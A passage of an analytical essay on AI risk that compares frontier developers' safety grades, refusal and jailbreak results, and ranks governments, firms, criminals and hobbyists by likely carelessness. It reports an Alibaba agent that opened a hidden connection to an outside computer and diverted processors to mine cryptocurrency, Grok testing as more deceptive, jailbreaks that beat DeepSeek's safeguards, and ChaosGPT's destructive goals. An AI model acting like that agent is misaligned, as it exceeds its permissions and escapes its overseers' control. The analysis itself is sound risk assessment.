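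In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Such tools would let developers act on a group decision, but somebody would still have to choose who belongs to the group.

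### When the group is wrong

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. This is a serious problem for AI, since somebody who thinks frontier systems are too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds them. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a vote among chief executives might go the other way.

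Developers that rely on the same evidence can also all make the same error. Suppose a safety test has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If ten developers each use a separate test with independent errors, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 65%, but the chance that a majority is wrong is below 0.02%. If all ten rely on one shared test, the chance that anyone wrongly goes ahead is only 10%, but when the test fails, all ten are wrong together and a vote would not help.

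Asking AI systems for a second opinion may not restore that independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. The answers may be similar because the models were trained on similar text, in which case 241 answers contain little more information than a few.

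The curse also applies when any one party can block an action. If five governments can each veto a safety agreement that would in fact be beneficial, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging it as harmful, there is a 58% chance that at least one will veto it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. So requiring every developer's consent before anyone releases a system would prevent reckless releases but also block many good ones. Similarly, a pact to slow down that needs every developer's signature could fail because of one developer's mistake.

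Disclosing a secret is also a unilateral step. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong. Ellsberg might have kept quiet if he had followed the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest also counting the views of outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the leak. Employees who think their AI company is underestimating the danger face the same question of whose views to count, as did the two former Anthropic safety researchers who went public in September 2026. If they had deferred to a more optimistic majority inside the company, the public would not have heard their warning.

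*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* presses this objection further, using a point that Bostrom and colleagues concede, that much historical progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* raises a different objection, that the curse is not a flaw of collective action for every kind of agent. That fits the original model, in which actors who know about the curse can raise their own thresholds for acting, but it gives little reassurance about developers who don't know how many rivals they have or how large their own errors are.

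The case for deference is strongest for steps that nobody can reverse. A society can learn from a maverick's failed experiment if it survives the failure, so a good historical record for mavericks is weak evidence about releases that might end in catastrophe. The case is weaker for a public warning, because other people can check whether it is true before they act on it.

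## How much do AI companies differ in how carefully they work?

The AI Safety Index is the fullest public evidence that developers differ in how carefully they work. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and three of the nine companies failed.

### Nine companies, from C+ to F

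The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

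| Company | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | F | No |
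| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | No |

The widest gap between companies next to each other in the ranking is between Google DeepMind and Meta. Below Meta, five companies from three continents scored within about half a point of each other. The difference of a hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to mean anything. Outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed about the larger gaps, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

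Since the Winter 2025 edition of the index, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and run more tests. Some of xAI's fall may come from changes in the index. The Future of Life Institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain, and xAI had a very serious incident in January. xAI also didn't answer the survey this time, though it had answered the previous one.

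### What the better-graded companies do

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine experts in biology and two in chemistry test how much the model could help someone make a known weapon. It ran some of its tests on a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can hide what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute found no tests of dangerous capabilities in what Mistral published about Mistral Large 3 or in what DeepSeek published about V4. xAI is in between. It tested Grok 4.1 on biology, chemistry and hacking, but reported nothing on whether the model could speed up AI research. No company, not even the leaders, ran a controlled trial to see whether people do better at dangerous tasks with its current flagship model than without it.

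The companies also differ in how much they publish about safety. Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model has more than fifty pages on chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 covers weapons, hacking and deception in about three. Anthropic has promised a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. A long report can still describe poor work, but it gives outsiders a better chance of finding the mistakes.

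OpenAI let five outside organisations test GPT-5.5 before release, including the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5. But OpenAI's testers finished only after the model was in wide use inside the company, whereas Meta's finished before that stage. The order matters because a misaligned model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company before any customer sees it. None of the nine companies reported hiring independent experts to check its safety evaluations.

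A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba keep the weights of their best models private. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish theirs, with no protection against tampering. Publishing weights has benefits, including for outside safety researchers, but it lets anyone with the skill remove the developer's safeguards.

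Keeping weights private helps only if thieves can't get them. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights, so the Future of Life Institute could not assess it. Google DeepMind's framework does tie each dangerous level of capability to a recommended level of security. Known breaches offer limited evidence about other companies. In 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, containing more than a million records, including users' chats. To report it, they had to guess at email addresses because DeepSeek listed no security contact, but the database was locked within about half an hour. In 2026 hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, which said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

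Rules for whistleblowers matter because employees may be the first to see that a company is ignoring a danger. Anthropic's public policy lets staff report breaches of its safety framework anonymously, while the institute found no whistleblowing policy from DeepSeek. On a scale from 0 to 10, Anthropic's rules scored 5.7, Google's 5.6, OpenAI's 5.4 and Meta's 4.7. No other company scored above 1. Meta's conduct is worse than its rules, since it obtained an order that forbids Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

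### How the models respond to dangerous requests

A company with excellent documents can still have a model that helps anyone who asks, so tests of the models themselves matter too. Stanford's AIR-Bench gives each model 5,694 requests across 314 risk categories and measures how many it appropriately refuses. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tests whether models refuse hazardous virology questions and how well AI agents resist attempts to use them for harm. The Future of Life Institute collected these results in May 2026, but they include no figures for Meta's Muse Spark.

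| Model | Requests refused (AIR-Bench) | Hazardous virology questions answered | Vulnerability of agents to attack (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 42% | 44.5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 93% | 84% | 41.5 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 99.5% | 68.0 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 77% | 44% | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 78% | 100% | 90.9 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 94% | 98% | 75.8 |
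| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 86% | 99.5% | Not available |
| Mistral, Mistral Large | 40% | 100% | 90.9 |

The Center for AI Safety labels its virology scores as refusals but treats lower scores as better, so they are presumably the share of questions that each model answered. Google's 77% on AIR-Bench is odd because Gemini scored 81% to 85% in each of the four areas that make up the total.

The results don't consistently follow country or grade. Z.ai's model refused slightly more of the AIR-Bench requests than OpenAI's did, and about twice as many as Mistral's. Grok, whose developer got an F, refused hazardous virology questions about as often as Claude, while Gemini, whose developer ranked third, answered nearly all of them. A developer may have chosen to answer such questions because they also have legitimate uses, such as vaccine research. Mistral is the only company that does badly on all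 three tests.

Most people who want help with a weapon won't stop at the first refusal, and may try a jailbreak, which is a way of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers it. In *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but low-skilled attackers got round its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. One jailbreak that worked had been circulating since the previous model. An earlier DeepSeek model had the same weakness. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body, tried a common jailbreak on several models. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

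Z.ai's newer GLM-5.2 did much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them both times. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it was working as an agent. But it never refused in ten tasks that gave no reason for asking it to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

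The comparison with American models isn't quite like for like. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but it tested the American models as the public gets them, with any extra filters their developers had added. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests, but anyone can download GLM-5.2 and use it without such filters, so a test for misuse should use the downloaded version. CAISI notes that users can also remove the model's remaining refusals, so misuse is at least as easy as its results suggest. The American government also has an interest in the outcome. Its announcement of the 2025 results quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

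### xAI and the Grok images

In January 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, xAI's model, would undress people in photographs. Over one 24-hour period it produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to press reports collected by the Future of Life Institute. Researchers estimated that it produced about three million in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 that depicted children.

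On 4 January the company blamed its users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. On 15 January it announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Journalists then found that people could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app and post them on X. In March three teenagers brought a class action, alleging that Grok had made sexual images from photographs of them.

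xAI had failed to prevent an obvious misuse, and then took eleven days to announce a partial fix after first responding in public. The delay is the more worrying part for catastrophic risk, which depends heavily on how a developer responds to warnings. xAI left the feature running in one product after restricting it in another.

xAI's safety documents have a similar weakness. Its tests found that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than before, but its framework doesn't specify how to respond to such a result. The framework sets numerical limits for some risks but doesn't connect them to particular safeguards or release decisions. xAI pays outsiders who find conventional security flaws but explicitly excludes problems with the model's behaviour from its reward programme, while Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works on a range of questions. The index's reviewers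 found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

But the images don't show that xAI would be equally lax about weapons, and Grok's virology results suggest that it isn't. Better-graded companies have also ignored warnings. Twelve OpenAI employees reportedly saw an imminent risk of serious harm in one user's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect, and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge eight months after the ban. OpenAI's chief executive later apologised, and the company loosened its rules for contacting the police.

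Alibaba's case is more encouraging. During training, one of its experimental agents opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no one had told it to do either. A company firewall detected this, and Alibaba's researchers published what had happened. The reviewers gave the company credit for its response.

### What the grades can reveal about carelessness

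Many of the marks are low because companies didn't disclose what they do. In the whistleblower scores, for example, a company gets zero for anything on which the institute found no information. Z.ai said that it had commissioned no outside tests, but Alibaba didn't say either way, so it may have commissioned some.

The index also reflects the institute's own views. Companies gain credit for answering its survey, supporting AI safety laws and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. These indicators are all in the information sharing domain. If we convert the letter grades to numbers and leave that domain out, the order stays the same except that Alibaba passes Z.ai. So the ranking depends little on those indicators, although the reviewers' opinions may have influenced the other domains as well.

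Ranking the companies only on the current harms domain, which relies most on how models and companies have behaved, changes the order more. Anthropic is still first, but Z.ai and Alibaba come just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta. xAI and Mistral are last.

Law and custom explain some of the differences in what companies publish. American companies often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies mostly respond to regulators, who can fine them or suspend their services. China has no binding national rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published their own frameworks, though all three have signed a set of general commitments from a government research institute. Chinese companies can do better than American ones on practices that Chinese law requires. For example, a national standard requires them to label AI-generated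 text, while the Future of Life Institute found no watermark in Anthropic's. The reviewers received a summary of Chinese rules to help them account for these legal differences.

Mistral has still published no framework, and it has less of an excuse because it signed the international commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. These ask companies to define what level of risk is intolerable, and not to develop a model at all if they can't keep its risks below that level. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said of military customers that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business".

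The companies differ least in existential safety, the domain closest to catastrophic misalignment. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The reviewers thought even the top three had no explicit strategy for keeping very capable AI under control, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. They also criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that the industry's lack of progress towards credible safety plans "is scandalous".

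The index is therefore better evidence about misuse than about misalignment. Companies clearly differ in their use of filters, private weights and tests for weapons knowledge, all of which make misuse harder today. If nobody yet knows how to align a dangerously capable system, a company with a D+ may be nearly as likely to lose control of one as a company with an F. The D+ company might still notice the problem sooner, because it monitors its models and lets outsiders test them.

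How careful a developer is also depends on what it would do with a dangerously capable system, and some of these companies may not have built one yet. If Mistral Large 3 is too weak to help anyone make a weapon, Mistral did no harm by skipping the tests. It could start testing when its models improve, and Meta's rise of two places in one edition suggests that a company can change its practice quickly. But a company that doesn't test its models may notice too late that they have become dangerous, especially if it has already published their weights.

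## Which governments, groups and individuals might be less careful than the leading companies?

The AI Safety Index grades nine companies. Nobody publishes similar grades for armies, intelligence agencies, cults or hobbyists, and some of them may be more careless than any company that got an F. But most of them could not train a frontier model, so they could cause a catastrophe only with a system that someone else built.

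### Training a dangerous system or modifying one

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and researchers who know how to use it. Outside the leading companies, probably only rich states and well-funded new firms could obtain both. Everyone else can misuse an existing model as supplied, or modify one.

Modifying a model is far cheaper than training it. People can remove a published model's safeguards, connect it to software that lets it act by itself, or retrain it for another purpose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes researchers who made one simple change to a system for designing non-toxic drugs, so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though turning a listed molecule into a weapon would take much more work.

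A modifier's q, its chance of reaching dangerous capability, therefore depends mostly on what developers do. q is close to zero until some developer trains a system at or near the dangerous level. It then rises if the developer publishes the weights, loses them to thieves or offers the model with weak filters. A developer's carelessness already includes the chance that somebody misuses its system, so adding the risk from a terrorist who misuses that system would count the same catastrophe twice.

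### Military and intelligence programmes

The best-documented state programme is American, and so far it mostly uses and adapts commercial models. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* (Engadget) says the department also plans to have companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Access to the best models doesn't guarantee good use of them. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems.

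Armies rush to adopt AI mainly because they fear an enemy will do so first. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy requires officials to arrange for the armed forces to get the newest models within 30 days of public release. It lists obstacles in testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Officials must report monthly on deployment speed in the main projects, but the unclassified text sets no comparable measure of accidents.

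Hegseth didn't define alignment, and he may have been thinking more of unreliable answers than of loss of control. Even so, in that sentence he made a single judgment about which risk is larger for every military system, including future ones that nobody has tested.

The Pentagon also wants models without their developers' limits on use, and the strategy requires new contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on limits covering mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply chain risk and had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers by September, as Vincent reported. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), but a ruling against the government in a related case still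 stands. This dispute is weak evidence about loss of control, because an army could reject a company's limits on targeting and still supervise the model closely. It does show that the Pentagon would rather lose a leading supplier than accept that supplier's limits.

Outsiders see little of this work. The Intercept had to sue for the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon signed in 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Intelligence agencies are even more secretive. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the public learned only through a 2014 leak that the National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. The leak suggested that the system might one day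 strike back with no human involved.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create new reporting requirements for the military's large AI contractors. Journalists have no comparable way to obtain contracts from the Chinese or Russian armed forces, so the American programme may look worse than theirs partly because more of it is public.

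Safety laws often exempt armies. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The law presumably still covers a model that a company also sells to the public, but not a version made only for an army. The article also exempts research and testing by anyone before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

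The preamble to the EU AI Act (2024) justifies the Act's military exemption partly on the ground that public international law already governs defence. But international law mainly restricts how armies fight and sets no technical standard for checking whether a model is misaligned. The scope of the exemption is also unclear because national security is hard to distinguish from public security, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out.

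### Why a state might be more careful than a company

Governments face no shareholder pressure for quarterly results, and they can pay for safety work that no customer would buy. They can also build more secure facilities than most companies can. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon is preparing secure sites for the planned training on classified data, would admit company staff only if they had security clearance, and intends to try unclassified data first. Such precautions would make a model harder to steal.

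States also have a strong interest in keeping control. Generals cannot plan a battle around a weapon they might be unable to control, and a government that lost control of a powerful AI system might also lose control of the country. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has called the weaponisation of AI models concerning.

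The history of nuclear weapons offers evidence both for and against relying on military discipline. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla and happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. The rules did forbid the captain to fire alone, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that luck prevented a catastrophe, because the two officers' consent would have been enough on any other submarine in the area.

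Accidents have also happened without commercial pressure. The Center for AI Safety cites Chernobyl and an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk, where the Soviet Union had a secret weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who predicted that the American security establishment would sometimes "lose control of what it creates".

States are probably better than companies at guarding a model against thieves. It is much more doubtful that they are more patient, because fear of an enemy can rush an army as much as pressure from shareholders can rush a company. A secure laboratory protects a model only while the model stays there, and Hegseth wants to give AI to three million military and civilian staff.

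### States that expect to lose

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who see a 99% chance of losing a war unless they give AI more control over their weapons, and a 10% chance of human extinction if they do. They argue that rational leaders might accept the risk of extinction.

Whether they would go ahead depends on how bad they think defeat is. If going ahead guaranteed victory as long as humanity survived, they would do it if they thought defeat was more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. If they still had an even chance of defeat when humanity survived, the threshold would be nearly a fifth. A dictator who expected to die after losing might well rate defeat as worse than both thresholds.

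Governments recognise a milder form of this pressure. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will restrict themselves less. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that the number later rose to 40, compared with more than 60 for the equivalent document in 2024.

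A losing state is likely to be short of money, chips and researchers, which limits the harm it could do with a system of its own. Even China has far less computing power than the United States. The easiest course for a weaker state would be to modify a published or stolen model, in secret and in a hurry. But a state doesn't have to be losing to put speed first. Hegseth's strategy does so while describing the United States as ahead of its adversaries.

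### New firms with little to lose

If a start-up with $500 million in assets causes $50 billion of damage, it can pay for at most 1% of it, while an established company worth hundreds of billions could in principle pay for all of it. A newcomer also has to attract customers from the leaders, and offering downloadable weights or a model that refuses fewer requests may be the cheapest way to do that.

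The three companies that failed the AI Safety Index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023, which fits the idea that a late start may make carelessness more tempting. They may also have had less time to write policies and hire safety staff. But a late start does not always make a company careless, since Anthropic got the best grade and was founded in 2021, more than five years after OpenAI.

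New firms with investors' backing can rent computing power and hire experienced researchers, and they can save money by starting from a published model. They may also escape notice for a while. Reflection, an American start-up, is not in the index of nine companies, but it was one of the firms that won permission in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. According to the Associated Press's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026), both Reflection and the chipmaker Nvidia make open-source models, and Michael has called an American alternative to China's open models a priority. There is no sign that Reflection is careless, but the deal shows that a government may favour newcomers partly because they publish their models.

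### Criminal groups

Most criminals want money. A gang that lives by theft or extortion needs working banks and living victims, so it has no reason to want a catastrophe, but it also has little reason to take precautions. The most likely way for it to cause a catastrophe is to remove a model's safeguards and release an agent that spreads further than intended.

Criminal groups can't match a frontier developer's computing power. They have skilled hackers who could try to steal a model, though nobody has reported that the thieves who broke into Mistral got the weights of an unpublished one. Criminal groups hide from the police, so no outsider reviews their methods.

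AI could give such groups abilities that only states have had. In 2015 a Russian military unit hacked Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. Hendrycks and colleagues think such an attack may have needed the skill of a nation-state, and warn that AI could make similar attacks easier.

### People who want humans replaced or destroyed

Some prominent people in AI would not regard it as a failure if AIs replaced humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, sees AIs as humanity's rightful heirs and has called the wish to keep humans in control "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, thinks that AIs could displace us from existence but that "we should not resist succession". Jürgen Schmidhuber, another leading AI scientist, has written that humans will not remain the crown of creation in the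 long run, and that this is all right.

These are opinions about the future, and nobody has shown that any of the three intends to bring that future about by releasing a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues also group such views with "accelerationism", the wish to develop AI as fast as possible, though many accelerationists want faster progress because they expect it to benefit people. The worrying case is somebody with these views in a senior job at a frontier developer. They might see a warning that humans were losing control as good news, and could weaken oversight from within. An outsider with the same beliefs would have to rely on other people's models.

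A few groups have tried to cause mass death. In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world, released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Because such a group intends harm rather than causing it through carelessness, p depends only on whether its attack works. The group is limited by its ability, which a dangerously capable model could supply.

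### Hobbyists and ChaosGPT

Hobbyists act mostly out of curiosity or for fun, with little money and almost no supervision. In 2023 Nakajima, an investor who was not primarily a software developer, wrote BabyAGI, a program that used GPT-4 to carry out tasks on its own. Nakajima told Fortune (2023) that he was surprised when other developers began to run the code.

That spring somebody modified a similar program, Auto-GPT, to create ChaosGPT, and gave it the goals of destroying humanity, ruling the world and becoming immortal. ChaosGPT could browse the web, run code and direct other AI agents. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it searched Google for the most destructive weapon, found the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba and then tried to win followers on Twitter. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it couldn't plan far ahead, hack computers,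 or survive and spread.

The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran through OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI could have cut it off, which it could not do to an agent running on downloaded weights. ChaosGPT failed in 2023, but that is little reassurance now, because agents have already tried to hack government websites without anyone giving them a destructive goal.

Hobbyists matter because there are so many of them. If a million people can run such an agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving it a murderous goal, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so. Regulators can do little to supervise them individually, and the EU AI Act's duties for users do not apply to people using AI in a purely personal capacity.

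### A rough ranking

Nobody has measured q or p for any of these actors, so ranking them by q × p is a matter of judgement. This order is for a typical actor of each kind at the end of 2026:

| Actor | Could train a frontier system? | Likely capability | Likely carelessness | Main signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Military and intelligence programmes of leading states | Yes, but they mostly adapt companies' models | High | Moderate, very uncertain | Secrecy, haste |
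| 2. New firms with little to lose | Some could | Medium | Moderate to high | Haste, weak safeguards |
| 3. States that expect to lose | A few could | Low to medium | High | Secrecy, haste |
| 4. People who want humans replaced or destroyed | Only inside a developer | Low | Very high | Weakened oversight, intended harm |
| 5. Criminal groups | No | Low | Moderate | Removed safeguards |
| 6. Hobbyists | No | Very low | Varies widely | Removed safeguards |

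This order depends mostly on capability, because carelessness can't exceed 100%, but one actor can easily be hundreds of times less likely than another to obtain a dangerous system. Suppose a military programme has a 50% chance of obtaining such a system and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, which adds 2.5% to the risk. A cult that was certain to cause a catastrophe with such a system would need a 2.5% chance of obtaining one to add as much risk.

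First place in the table is the least certain. If secure facilities and the wish to keep control reduce risk more than haste and secrecy increase it, military programmes may be safer than the leading companies, and new firms would move to the top. The bottom half could change faster. If any developer published the weights of a dangerously capable model, cults, gangs and hobbyists would gain access to it at once, and together they might soon pose more risk than the actors at the top.

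## Are the most capable developers also the more careful ones?

Cults, gangs and hobbyists add little to the risk today because they aren't capable enough. If the careless companies were also incapable, the least careful developer would matter far less than the argument about it implies. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection on their website, but it deserves a fuller statement than they give it.

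### Why capability and care might go together

A company with the money, computers and researchers to train a frontier model also has a lot to lose. Its corporate customers may leave after a scandal, its investors want to protect their stake, and courts can make it pay for the damage it does. Journalists and regulators also watch it more closely than they watch start-ups. A reckless developer escapes most of this pressure, but few investors would give it enough money to train a frontier model.

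Making a model safe also takes some of the same skills as making it capable. A team that can't work out why its model misbehaves will have trouble improving it, and customers who let an AI agent handle their accounts want it to follow instructions. Safety is also expensive, and a rich company can afford it more easily than a poor one. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that watching its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

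If the objection is right, more careless developers have a lower chance, q, of reaching dangerous capability. The best way to reduce total risk might then be to make the leading companies even more careful.

### Capability scores beside safety grades

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first scores from a new version. Here they are beside the grades from the Future of Life Institute, which rest largely on what companies disclose:

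| Company | Safety grade, July | Best model, 27 October | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Z.ai | D- | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| DeepSeek | F | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |

Three weeks later, all three leaders had higher scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon next with 60. The order of the companies had not changed, and it is the same in the safety index. If capability and safety grades were unrelated, the same three of the nine graded companies would lead both lists only about one time in 84.

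So the pattern behind the objection is real, but part of it may come from the way the Future of Life Institute collects its evidence, since a large company has more staff to write safety reports and answer surveys. On current harms, where disclosure matters less, Z.ai was close behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The safety index also leaves out some capable developers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI is not among the nine companies graded, but its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, well ahead of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's best models. It also beat every American model on one test of agents working at a computer's command line.

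### xAI

xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, is the clearest exception. It got an F in July, but in August its new model, Grok 4.6, scored 61 on the previous version of the capability index, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That was 23 points more than Grok 4.3, the model in the refusal tests of May 2026.

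By late October, xAI had dropped out of the top six. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google DeepMind the sixth. But xAI was joint second in August, so it can't be far from the frontier, and one strong release could bring it back.

xAI doesn't lack computing power either. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. A company can rent out its computers, so owning the largest site doesn't guarantee that it will train the largest model. Still, the objection predicts that a company with an F would struggle to get such resources, and xAI's owner has more of them in one place than anybody else.

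Reputational pressure doesn't seem to have held xAI back much. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce a July 2025 headline about xAI winning a Defense Department contract while a version of Grok was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. xAI released Grok 4.6 seven months after the scandal over sexualised images. Losing some customers' trust may matter less to xAI because its owner also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

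xAI may be less careless about catastrophes than its grade from the Future of Life Institute suggests, since Grok refused hazardous virology questions about as often as Claude did. xAI may also have improved since it was graded. But even if capable companies tend to be careful, one capable, careless company is enough to create the danger.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most estimates of the gap between leading AI developers and their followers compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are private. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these estimates also roughly show where China stands, although some of the best Chinese models are closed.

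The research group Epoch AI has measured the gap between open and closed models several times. Its *Open-weight models* collects the results, which cover overall ability, hacking and reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. An online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matches each new open model with the first closed model to get the same Artificial Analysis score. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

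| Source | Ability compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
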